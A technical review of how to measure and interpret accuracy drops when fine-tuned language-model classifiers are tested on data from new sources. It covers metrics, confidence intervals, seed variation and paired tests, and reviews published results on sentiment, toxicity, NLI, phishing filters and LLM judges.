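Macro-F1 can change with class frequencies, despite its reputation for coping with unequal classes. With recalls of 70% and 97%, it moves by 12 points as the class frequencies vary. It held steady in a simulation in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024), but the simulated model was equally likely to identify the right answer for either class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists macro-F1 among the measures that change with class frequencies.

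A report on a new dataset should therefore give the accuracy of always choosing the most common label (the majority-class baseline) and the recall for every class. In the example, the baseline shows that when 80% of the texts are positive, labelling them all positive would be more accurate than using the classifier. The recalls show that the classifier still separates the classes as well as before.

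Macro-F1 is useful alongside these figures because it also falls when a classifier assigns a rare label too often. Its formula needs to be stated because some researchers average the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table, while others average precision and recall over the classes, then compute F1 from the two averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two versions can rank classifiers differently.

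The tester can also use the recalls to recompute both accuracies at the same class frequencies. In the example, this reduces the drop to zero. When the recalls have changed as well, the size of the drop depends on the frequencies chosen, and the sensible choice is the frequencies expected in use.

All the measures so far depend on the classifier's threshold. AUC, Fomin's main measure, doesn't, and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that it is the steadiest measure as class frequencies vary. It belongs beside accuracy at the original threshold, not in place of it. If every score falls by 0.3 on the new texts, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, yet a threshold of 0.5 now misses many positives. A steady AUC with falling recall suggests that the threshold no longer fits, whereas a fall in AUC means that the classifier ranks the texts less well. The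 tester should fix the threshold on ID data, because choosing it on the OOD test labels hides the problem. (Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right is a separate matter, which calibration error measures.)

### Answers that match no label

Testers usually count an output that contains no label as an error, as Bobe and colleagues did. If such outputs are more common on new data, they add to the drop even when the model has interpreted the text correctly.

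The rate of unreadable answers can vary a great deal between sources. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a prompted 8-billion-parameter model judged whether prompts were safe. It named neither label for 2.57% of the in-domain prompts, 12.06% of prompts from forums and 0.01% of a set of benign prompts. Unreadable answers could account for up to 9.5 points of a drop in accuracy between the first two sets. If fine-tuning teaches a model to stick to the labels, some of its gain over the untuned model will come from better formatting.

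Fine-tuned models can still omit the requested answer line. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the share of outputs without this line ranged from 3% to 41% across LoRA runs that differed only in random seed.

Suppose accuracy, with unreadable outputs counted as wrong, falls from 90% to 80% while the share of unreadable outputs rises from 1% to 9%. Among readable outputs, accuracy falls only from 90.9% to 87.9%, so most of the 10-point drop is a formatting problem. The figures for readable outputs may understate the drop, however, since the hardest texts may be the ones the model fails to answer. Reporting the unreadable share for each dataset, with accuracy computed both ways, lets readers judge. Reading the model's scores for the label words, as *VRLLM* does, avoids unreadable outputs.

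### Confidence intervals

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas. For accuracy a on n independent items,

standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is a ± 1.96 standard errors. If classifier A scored 75% on 1,000 new texts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/1,000) = 1.37 points, and the interval runs from 72.3% to 77.7%.

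Classifier A's accuracy of 95% on 1,000 ID texts has a standard error of 0.69 points, and its OOD accuracy has a standard error of 1.37 points. The two test sets contain different texts, so the standard error of the drop is √(1.37² + 0.69²) = 1.53 points. The drop is 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23.

With 100 texts, the 95% interval around 75% would extend about 8.5 points each way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated test sets of known difficulty and found that such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. If a classifier gets all 100 right, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. They recommend the Wilson score interval, which in that case runs from 96.3% to 100%, or a simple Bayesian one. The usual formula is fine for thousands of items.

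Test items are often related, for instance when several comments come from the same thread, and related items carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller therefore treats each group of related items as a cluster when computing the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

### Variation between training runs

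The intervals above apply to one trained classifier. Training it again with another random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new output layer, gives a different classifier. The resulting classifiers can differ far more on new data than on ID data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested whether each classifier could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentence pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Results on most other types of pair in the same OOD test were fairly consistent across seeds.

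Larger models show the same pattern, at least in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model with six seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 points on ID recordings and 8.57 points on recordings from another source, and the seed that did best on the ID recordings did worst on the others. Picking the run with the highest ID score is therefore not a way to find a robust one. More test items don't help either. When Ginjala and colleagues almost quadrupled their set of accented speech, the interval for a measure of accent disparity shrank ninefold, but the variation between seeds barely changed.

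ID scores aren't always stable either. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 points, depending on the task.

Some of the variation in test error between fine-tuning runs is test-set noise, because equally good classifiers make mistakes on different items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between classifiers, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two BERT sizes. For the smaller BERT, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true error was only 0.21 points. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real.

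Testers should train the model several times, if resources allow, and compute the drop for each run. Three runs with drops of 14, 20 and 26 points have a mean of 20, but with so few runs the 95% interval for that mean is wide, from about 5 to 35. Detecting small differences between training methods takes many more runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that it would have taken about 11 seeds per method to confirm a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to confirm a 3.2-point effect.

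### Paired tests for perturbed copies

When the tester alters the original test texts, each altered text is paired with its original, and treating the two sets as unrelated discards that information. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right, and 880 after the tester adds typos. The formula for unrelated samples gives a drop of 2 percentage points with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the drop could be due to chance.

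We can also compare the results text by text. If b = 35 texts went from right to wrong and c = 15 went from wrong to right, the other 950 results stayed the same. The drop is still (b − c)/n = 2 points, but its standard error is now √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 0.70 points, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

McNemar's test measures how unlikely such a split would be if changes in either direction were equally likely. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 19²/50 = 7.22, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. When fewer than 25 results change, *evalci*, a free Python library for such comparisons (Chandrahas, 2026), uses exact binomial probabilities instead. The test can also compare the fine-tuned and untuned models, since both label the same texts, but not ID and OOD accuracy, which are measured on different, unpaired texts.

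Ackerman and colleagues found that harmless alterations often corrected mistakes as well as causing them, so a small average drop can hide many changed answers. The number of mistakes corrected and the number caused both belong in the report.

If each text has several altered copies, the copies aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. For a classifier, the tester draws n original texts at random with replacement, keeps every copy of each, recomputes the drop, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

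Testing many alterations or datasets makes false positives likely. Among 20 alterations that do nothing, about one will appear significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction guards against this. The tester sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

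## Drops measured on sentiment, toxicity and topic datasets

Song and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of BERT, T5-large and Llama 2 on the same sentiment, toxicity and news topic tasks. Their results compare these three generations of model on data from new sources, but don't include the untuned models.

### From Amazon reviews to film reviews and tweets

The three sentiment classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. The OOD test sets, the same three that BOSS uses, are SST-5 (film reviews), DynaSent (difficult sentences) and SemEval (tweets).

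| Model | Amazon (ID) | SST-5 | DynaSent | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.38% | 68.47% | 42.71% | 44.97% |
| T5-large | 90.11% | 76.12% | 47.73% | 50.07% |
| Llama 2 | 97.15% | 74.16% | 42.73% | 39.21% |

These accuracies give the following drops in percentage points. The figure after each drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, with chance set at one third.

| Model | SST-5 | DynaSent | SemEval |
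|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.9 (62%) | 47.7 (16%) | 45.4 (20%) |
| T5-large | 14.0 (75%) | 42.4 (25%) | 40.0 (29%) |
| Llama 2 | 23.0 (64%) | 54.4 (15%) | 57.9 (9%) |

Llama 2 has the highest score on the held-out Amazon data, by almost 7 points, but the lowest on the SemEval tweets, where it trails T5-large by 11. Choosing a classifier by its held-out score would therefore have meant using the worst one for tweets.

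Llama 2 also has the largest drop on every test set, partly because its in-distribution accuracy is higher. Llama 2 and BERT both average 52% across the three OOD sets, although Llama 2 drops by an average of 45 points and BERT by 38. T5-large averages 58%.

Song and colleagues give one accuracy per classifier and test set and don't report how much it varies between training runs. They took their BERT classifier from earlier work, and don't give the size of their Llama 2 or say whether they used LoRA. Differences in training may therefore explain some of the gaps between models.

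Llama 2's 97% on Amazon is unusually high. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on Amazon reviews and got 90.63%, about the same as BERT and T5-large. Llama 2 may be better at the task, or its pretraining data may have included some of the reviews, in which case its measured drops are larger than the accuracy it really loses outside its training distribution.

### How much the class frequencies could explain

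The above-chance shares assume that each label makes up a third of every test set, which may be wrong for Amazon. Yuan and colleagues describe balancing the classes in their sentiment data, but before fine-tuning, their 3-billion-parameter T5 got 84.55% of the Amazon reviews right and only 34% to 38% of the texts in the three OOD sets. The most likely explanation is that the model answered "positive" nearly every time and that about 85% of the Amazon test reviews are positive.

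A classifier that recognises 95% of positive reviews and 65% of the others would score 90.4% on these test reviews. With the same recalls, it would score 75% if the three labels were equally common. If Song and colleagues used the same test reviews, a change in class frequencies could therefore explain T5-large's whole drop on SST-5, from 90% to 76%.

Differences in class balance can't fully explain Llama 2's largest drops. It made so few mistakes on Amazon that it must have labelled at least 82% of the negative and neutral reviews correctly. If it handled those two classes about equally well, it would score at least 88% on a balanced set of Amazon reviews, at least 45 points above its DynaSent score. Recall for each class would show how much of the other drops class balance explains, but Song and colleagues report only accuracy.

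### Toxicity

For toxicity, the training data was Civil Comments, a collection of user comments from a moderated website. The OOD sets include ToxiGen, which contains short machine-generated statements, many about social groups, and Implicit Hate, which contains tweets.

| Model | Civil Comments (ID) | ToxiGen | Drop | Implicit Hate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.46% | 66.74% | 21.7 | 64.53% | 23.9 |
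| T5-large | 90.57% | 65.78% | 24.8 | 63.93% | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 | 97.71% | 65.57% | 32.1 | 67.69% | 30.0 |

Llama 2 again leads on the original data, by at least 7 points, and most of that lead disappears on the new data. On ToxiGen the three models are within 1.2 points of each other. The BOSS version of ToxiGen has only 940 test texts, so the 95% interval around each score extends about 3 points either way, and the order of the three means nothing. Llama 2 does lead on Implicit Hate, by 3 or 4 points. (On AdvCivil, a set of deliberately altered comments, all three did far worse.)

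Small gaps also deserve little weight because Song and colleagues report slightly different scores for the same classifier on the same unaltered test set in different tables. T5-large, for example, scores 63.93% on Implicit Hate in one table and 62.07% in another.

Class frequencies also affect these scores. Among the models that Yuan and colleagues ran without fine-tuning, one scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 38.5% on Implicit Hate, while another scored 89.7% and 63.6%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each dataset, as they would if one model labeled nearly everything toxic and the other labeled nearly everything benign. If so, always answering "benign" would score about 90% on Civil Comments and 62% on Implicit Hate, close to the scores of the fine-tuned BERT and T5-large.

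The fine-tuned classifiers may still be much more useful than such a filter, but only the recall for each class would show it.

### News topics

The third task was to sort texts into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifiers were trained on AG News, a dataset of news articles, and Song and colleagues tested them on tweets. T5-large scored 89.01%, BERT 88.57% and Llama 2 86.42%.

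Song and colleagues don't report accuracy on AG News itself, so we can't compute the drops. But since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the drops are at most 11.0 points for T5-large, 11.4 for BERT and 13.6 for Llama 2. Even these upper limits are smaller than every drop in the sentiment table.

SemEval also consists of tweets, so their informal style can't fully explain why sentiment classifiers do so badly on it. Topic classifiers may transfer more easily because the names of teams, companies and countries indicate the topic in both articles and tweets. The boundary between sports and business stories is also probably clearer than the one between neutral and mildly positive tweets.

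### Fine-tuned and untuned Llama 2 on the same data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. (They are a different team from the one behind *GLUE-X*.)

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset and then tested it on others. For sentiment, they trained on Amazon reviews and tested on SST-2 and Yelp. They did the same for paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing, and for natural language inference (NLI). The untuned model received up to six solved examples in its prompt, or seven for NLI. Both versions had to choose the most probable of the permitted label words, so neither could lower its accuracy by giving an unreadable answer.

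On SST-2 and Yelp, the best fine-tuned models did about as well as untuned Llama 2. On the OOD sets for paraphrase detection and NLI, the fine-tuned models did consistently better than untuned Llama 2.

The sentiment result is less surprising because, even on the original Amazon reviews, the fine-tuned models scored slightly below the untuned model with examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was already good at sentiment, so fine-tuning could add little.

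This result compares two versions of a model on one dataset, whereas the drops of 23 to 58 points that Song and colleagues measured for Llama 2 compare one classifier's scores on two datasets. Because the baselines differ, the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues used only two labels, positive and negative, and counted Yelp reviews with three stars or fewer as negative. Their test sets contain no tweets. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they don't show whether fine-tuning on Amazon reviews helped or harmed Llama 2 on SemEval.

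### The explanation from the output space

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 to write summaries and questions. On new datasets for these tasks, the fine-tuned models did worse than the untuned one, which is the opposite of the result for classification. Yang and colleagues think the difference may come from the output space, the set of answers a task allows.

Datasets for the same classification task share a few fixed labels, so on a new dataset a fine-tuned model can combine what it learned in pretraining with what it learned about the labels. In text generation tasks, the outputs differ more between datasets. For instance, a model trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries of BBC articles has to write summaries of several sentences when it is tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

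Another of their experiments supports part of this account. Models fine-tuned on classification mostly produced class labels when asked to write summaries or questions, and their output had almost zero overlap with the reference texts. A different prompt format sometimes fixed this. Fine-tuning had thus made the models more likely to output a label, which is a serious fault in a summariser but harmless in a classifier.

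The explanation covers the contrast between classification and writing, but not the drops between classification datasets. Song and colleagues used the same three labels for Amazon, SST-5 and DynaSent, yet Llama 2 lost 23 points on SST-5 and 54 on DynaSent. Yang and colleagues say their study leaves open why classification and writing differ.

Adding solved examples to every training prompt helped text-generation models on new data, but plain fine-tuning worked better for classification. The examples contain labels, so the classifier may have learned to copy a label from them instead of inferring it from the text.

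### When fine-tuning helps on new data

Other comparisons with untuned models give mixed results. *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports experiments with Llama 3 8B and OLMo, an openly documented language model. Outside the training domain, the fine-tuned models generalised well on NLI but got worse on paraphrase detection, where Yang and colleagues had found an improvement. Among the training datasets, fine-tuning helped most on those the model hadn't learned to handle in pretraining and didn't help on those where pretraining had already produced gains.

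If the same holds for new data, fine-tuning should help most where the untuned model is weak. Two studies of more specialised tasks fit this idea. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) studies how to decide whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same item. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one product dataset improved its results on other product datasets for five of the six training sets. The average gain was 59% of the gain from fine-tuning on the target dataset itself. For example, if fine-tuning on the target dataset raised the F1 score from 60 to 80, fine-tuning on another product dataset would raise it to about 72.

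*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports gains for much smaller models on Italian medical texts. On six datasets not used in training, fine-tuning improved Llama 3.2 1B by 11.9 points, Qwen3 1.7B by 6.1 and Gemma 3 1B by 3.9 over the best prompting method for each original model. These gains were considerably smaller than those on the training datasets. The models were fine-tuned on several datasets at once, which probably prepares a model for a new source better than one dataset does.

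### Stronger models have more to lose

The clearest evidence of harm comes from newer models that were already good at the task. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through the companies' paid services. They trained on 10,000 examples from SNLI, whose sentences are based on photo captions. They tested the models on eleven OOD sets, split into standard and hard groups, and averaged the results over five training runs.

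| Model | Version | SNLI (ID) | Standard OOD sets | Hard OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Untuned | 85.02% | 83.03% | 64.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned | 92.47% | 79.63% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Untuned | 82.39% | 79.15% | 76.85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fine-tuned | 92.61% | 81.38% | 65.90% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points but lowered it on the hard sets, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. On the standard sets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points and Gemini's rose by 2.

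We can also use these figures to separate the drop that fine-tuning causes from the drop that was already there. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores 32.9 points lower on the hard sets than on SNLI. The untuned model already scores 20.3 points lower, so most of the drop exists without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds the other 12.6 points by raising the SNLI score by 7.5 points and lowering the hard-set score by 5.1. Only the 5.1-point loss makes the classifier worse on new data. For Gemini, most of the drop comes from fine-tuning. The untuned version scores only 5.5 points lower on the hard sets than on SNLI, and fine-tuning adds 21.2 points to that gap, about half of which is lost accuracy on the hard sets.

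Stacey and colleagues called a dataset hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. This exaggerates GPT-4o-mini's loss on the hard sets, because the rule favours datasets on which that model did badly. This is less of a problem for Gemini, which wasn't used in the selection but lost more.

Several differences may explain why fine-tuning improved Llama 2 on new NLI data but harmed GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The untuned Llama 2 was probably much weaker at NLI, so it had more to learn from the training examples. The training data also differed. Yang and colleagues used MNLI, which covers ten genres of written and spoken English, whereas SNLI covers only captions. The choice of OOD sets could matter too, since fine-tuning harmed the newer models mostly on the hard ones.

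The result is a reason to test a strong model untuned before fine-tuning it on a narrow dataset. However, it comes from NLI rather than sentiment analysis, and the models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current.

### Does a larger model lose less?

The cleanest way to study the effect of model size is to compare models from one family that differ in little else. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2023 with T5, and the table compares T5-large (740 million parameters) with the 3-billion-parameter version. They trained both models on the same dataset for each task. The toxicity average covers ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, but not the altered comments in AdvCivil.

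| Task | Model | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | T5-large | 90.9% | 57.5% | 33.5 |
| Sentiment | T5-3B | 90.6% | 58.7% | 31.9 |
| Toxicity | T5-large | 87.2% | 66.3% | 20.9 |
| Toxicity | T5-3B | 86.3% | 66.9% | 19.4 |
| NLI | T5-large | 89.4% | 45.5% | 43.9 |
| NLI | T5-3B | 90.6% | 51.9% | 38.7 |

The larger model has a smaller drop on all three tasks, but the difference is less than 2 points on sentiment and toxicity. It does 1 point worse on SST. Its out-of-distribution accuracy is clearly higher only on NLI, by about 6 points.

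The comparison is less precise than it appears in the table. Yuan and colleagues call the smaller model T5-large in some places and T5-base, which is smaller still, in others. They also report a second set of toxicity scores for it, which would make its drop 24.6 points instead of 20.9. That 3.7-point difference exceeds the larger model's apparent advantage on toxicity.

Yuan and colleagues also trained many classifiers with different model sizes, training steps, amounts of data and numbers of trainable weights, and plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy. For sentiment, most results for T5-small lay on a shallow line. Those for T5-base and T5-large lay on a steeper one, so each extra point of ID accuracy on Amazon came with a larger gain on the OOD sets. For NLI, the plots were V-shaped because OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered as ID accuracy rose. Larger models may therefore help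 more once they are past the bottom of the V, although these plots don't separate the effect of size from the effects of data and training time.

Model size is a poor guide to OOD accuracy across model families. Song and colleagues' Llama 2 classifier was 6 points less accurate than T5-large on the OOD sentiment sets, although even the smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as T5-large.

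Stacey and colleagues found that newer closed-source models, including Cohere's Command R, had a large advantage on NLI over the older RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The older two were trained on all of SNLI, about 550,000 examples, rather than the 10,000 used for the newer models.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | Standard OOD sets | Hard OOD sets | Drop on hard sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.63% | 76.92% | 42.62% | 50.0 |
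| DeBERTa-large | 93.13% | 79.52% | 48.42% | 44.7 |
| Command R | 91.14% | 82.51% | 59.48% | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.47% | 79.63% | 59.62% | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.61% | 81.38% | 65.90% | 26.7 |

All five models score between 91% and 93% on SNLI, so the held-out score doesn't show how much they differ on the hard sets, where the newer models lead by at least 11 points. Their lead is much smaller on the standard sets, where GPT-4o-mini is only 0.1 points ahead of DeBERTa-large.

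Size is only one possible reason for the lead. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models also had far more pretraining and may have seen some of the test sets during it. These models were also fine-tuned on far fewer SNLI examples, which may have preserved more of their original abilities.

For models with 70 billion parameters, the evidence is thin. A useful experiment would fine-tune several sizes of one model on a single sentiment, toxicity or topic dataset, then report accuracy on both that dataset and others. The studies that come closest each lack part of this:

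- *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) covers Llama 2 and Llama 3 at both 7 or 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A fine-tuned Llama 3 70B did best on topic classification of newsgroup posts and on recognising the intent of user requests, but these are scores on the datasets used for training.
- *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) includes in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy for fine-tuned Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. It measures how well they retain and use factual knowledge, not how well they classify texts.
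- *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) deals with models that grade other models' answers, including Latxa 70B. It recommends using large models without fine-tuning when the only training data comes from another domain. Fine-tuning Latxa slightly improved its agreement with the reference grades on qualities such as conciseness and readability, but generally reduced it on the others, including factuality.

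## Drops measured in phishing filters, answer judges and AI-text detectors

Developers also fine-tune classifiers to filter phishing emails, grade the answers of other language models, and flag text that an AI probably wrote. All three kinds of text keep changing after training because attackers rewrite their emails and companies release new models.

### Phishing filters

Bobe and colleagues used three email collections to test which language models make phishing filters that cope with varied email. Enron holds about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s, mostly formal business writing, with nearly equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. SpamAssassin has about 6,600 emails from technical mailing lists, newsletters and private correspondence. The newest collection has over 18,600 examples from around 2020. It must include some emails that aren't phishing, although the paper describes it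 as consisting only of phishing, because untuned Llama's reported precision on it is 53%, and precision would be 100% if every email were phishing.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral with QLoRA. After trying 24 random combinations of settings, they found that the runs that converged differed by less than two F1 points, so they kept one configuration (rank 16, three epochs) for everything. Each model then had one version trained on Enron alone and another trained on all three collections. These are the weighted F1 scores:

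| Model | Enron test: untuned | Enron test: trained on Enron | Combined test: untuned | Combined test: trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 91.3 |
| Mistral 12B | 47.8 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |

The second Llama filter had trained on mail from every source in its test set, so Llama's fall from 78.3 to 66.5 isn't an OOD drop. Bobe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Llama fails to generalise and that Gemma does well on varied data. Running the Enron-trained filter on SpamAssassin mail would measure an OOD drop. They planned to test every filter on all three collections, but they report no such result.

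The table shows that fine-tuning helped in all six cases, by between 8 and 41 points, but it is weaker evidence about which model is best. Gemma's score of 59.7 when trained and tested on Enron is strangely low. Enron makes up about 57% of the three collections. If the combined test set has the same proportions, the Gemma trained on all three must get at least 85% of the Enron emails right to reach its overall accuracy of 91%, while the Gemma trained only on Enron got 64% right. This could mean Gemma needs variety to learn, as Bobe and colleagues think, but a single bad training run could also explain the result, and they don't report repeated runs.

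The labels may also be unreliable. Bobe and colleagues used their best Gemma filter to look for labelling mistakes, and it confidently predicted a different label for 18% of the emails across the three collections. This is hard to reconcile with the filter's 91% accuracy on its test set, unless the test set has a very different mix of emails.

Bobe and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning before the label (chain of thought). The training answers covered warning signs such as threats, odd greetings and requests for passwords. On the combined test set, Llama scored 72.7, Gemma 70.5 and Mistral 75.7. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama gained 6 points, Mistral lost 8 and Gemma lost 21, although Bobe and colleagues say that only Mistral clearly benefited.

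Llama's result probably reflects the formatting of its outputs more than its ability to detect phishing. Its precision was 99.94% and its recall 57.17%, both averaged over the two classes. If Llama had mislabeled the other 43% of emails, those mistakes would have lowered the precision of whichever label it gave. Most likely, about 43% of its outputs were unreadable and so counted as errors.

*Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. It describes small LLMs and older kinds of classifier trained on either SpamAssassin or CEAS_08 and tested on two other email collections, Enron and Ling, the latter from a linguists' mailing list. The small LLMs, which were trained on explanations as well as labels, reportedly did well on the unseen collections too. Some classifiers in the comparison reached accuracies of 78.5%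 and 83.6% on Ling with F1 scores below 0.5, so accuracy alone would have made them look much better than they were.

### Judges trained on one grading format

An LLM judge reads a question and one or more answers written by other models, and returns a verdict. Some judges choose the better of two answers, and others score a single answer. Either way, the verdict comes from a small fixed set, so a fine-tuned judge is a classifier with a long input.

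Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges, all built on early Llama models, on each other's test sets. The table gives accuracy on two sets of paired answers. For the Prometheus test, where the judges give scores, it gives the correlation with the reference scores.

| Judge | Trained to | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
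|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | compare two answers | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | compare two answers | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | do both | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | score one answer | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | (prompted only) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

The losses are largest where the format changes. Prometheus beats GPT-4 at scoring but is nearly useless when asked to compare. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and compared the two scores themselves, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. So a large part of its failure came from the unfamiliar question, and the rest remained even with the question it knew. Between judges that both compare answers, transfer is patchy but much better. Auto-J even beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. (GPT-4 also wrote the reference verdicts for the JudgeLM and Prometheus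 tests, which probably flatters it there.)

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges on four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. Every fine-tuned judge scored below 50% on all four sets, so it picked the wrong answer more often than not. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a narrow classifier for its own training data. To test this, they trained three new judges on the JudgeLM data: Vicuna (a chat model based on Llama) writing its verdict as text, Vicuna with a new output layer, and a DeBERTa model about 20 times smaller. The three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test. They also agreed with one another more than with GPT-4, with an F1 of 83 to 85 between their verdicts and about 65 between theirs and GPT-4's. The training data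 evidently mattered more to the verdicts than the underlying model.

Huang and colleagues also claim that the judges had lost the ability to follow instructions, but their evidence is mixed. Auto-J did no better at spotting false answers when the prompt told it to look for them (58.3%, against 59.6% without the instruction). On a safety test, however, the matching instruction raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. The judges trail GPT-4, but so would most models of their size in 2024. Huang and colleagues didn't run the untuned Llama and Vicuna models, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning took away abilities or these small models never had them.

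### Judges facing new questions and newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested the untuned models as well as the fine-tuned ones. The main dataset contains competition mathematics problems with known solutions. Each test item is a problem with two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and the judge must pick the right one. The test presents each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gives credit only if the judge is correct both times. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and always choosing the first answer scores zero.

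They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B on 70,000 such pairs. The results below are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on a correct and an incorrect verdict for the same item to make the correct one more probable. Half of these test problems also appeared in the judges' training data, but with different answers to grade.

| Judge | Untuned, seen problems | Untuned, unseen problems | Fine-tuned, seen problems | Fine-tuned, unseen problems |
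|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 28.7% | 29.1% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 37.7% | 38.0% | 79.1% | 69.7% |

Mistral 24B has the largest drop on unseen problems, 9.4 points, but it is still the best judge on those problems by more than 10 points. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them by almost 32 points. Choosing the judge with the smallest drop would mean choosing Llama, the worst of the three.

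The unseen problems come from the same dataset as the seen ones, so this isn't a change of source either. The last column is an ordinary held-out score, and the column before it is inflated. The judge had presumably learned something about each training problem, perhaps its solution, that helped it grade new answers to the same problem. If a developer splits a judge's data into training and test sets by answer pair, the same problems end up in both, and the held-out score will be several points too high.

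In their other comparison, which involves a real change of source, Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B. They then tested the judges on answers to the same problems from newer models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers. On unseen problems, Mistral 24B trained with DPO fell from 68.6% to 65.4%.

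But untuned Mistral 24B also fell, from 40.8% to 38.0%, so nearly all of that 3-point drop was there before fine-tuning. Stronger models probably make mistakes that are harder to spot. When the judge was trained with a combination of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning, the drop was 6 points, and about half of it came from the training. On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge, the DPO judge lost less than 1 point.

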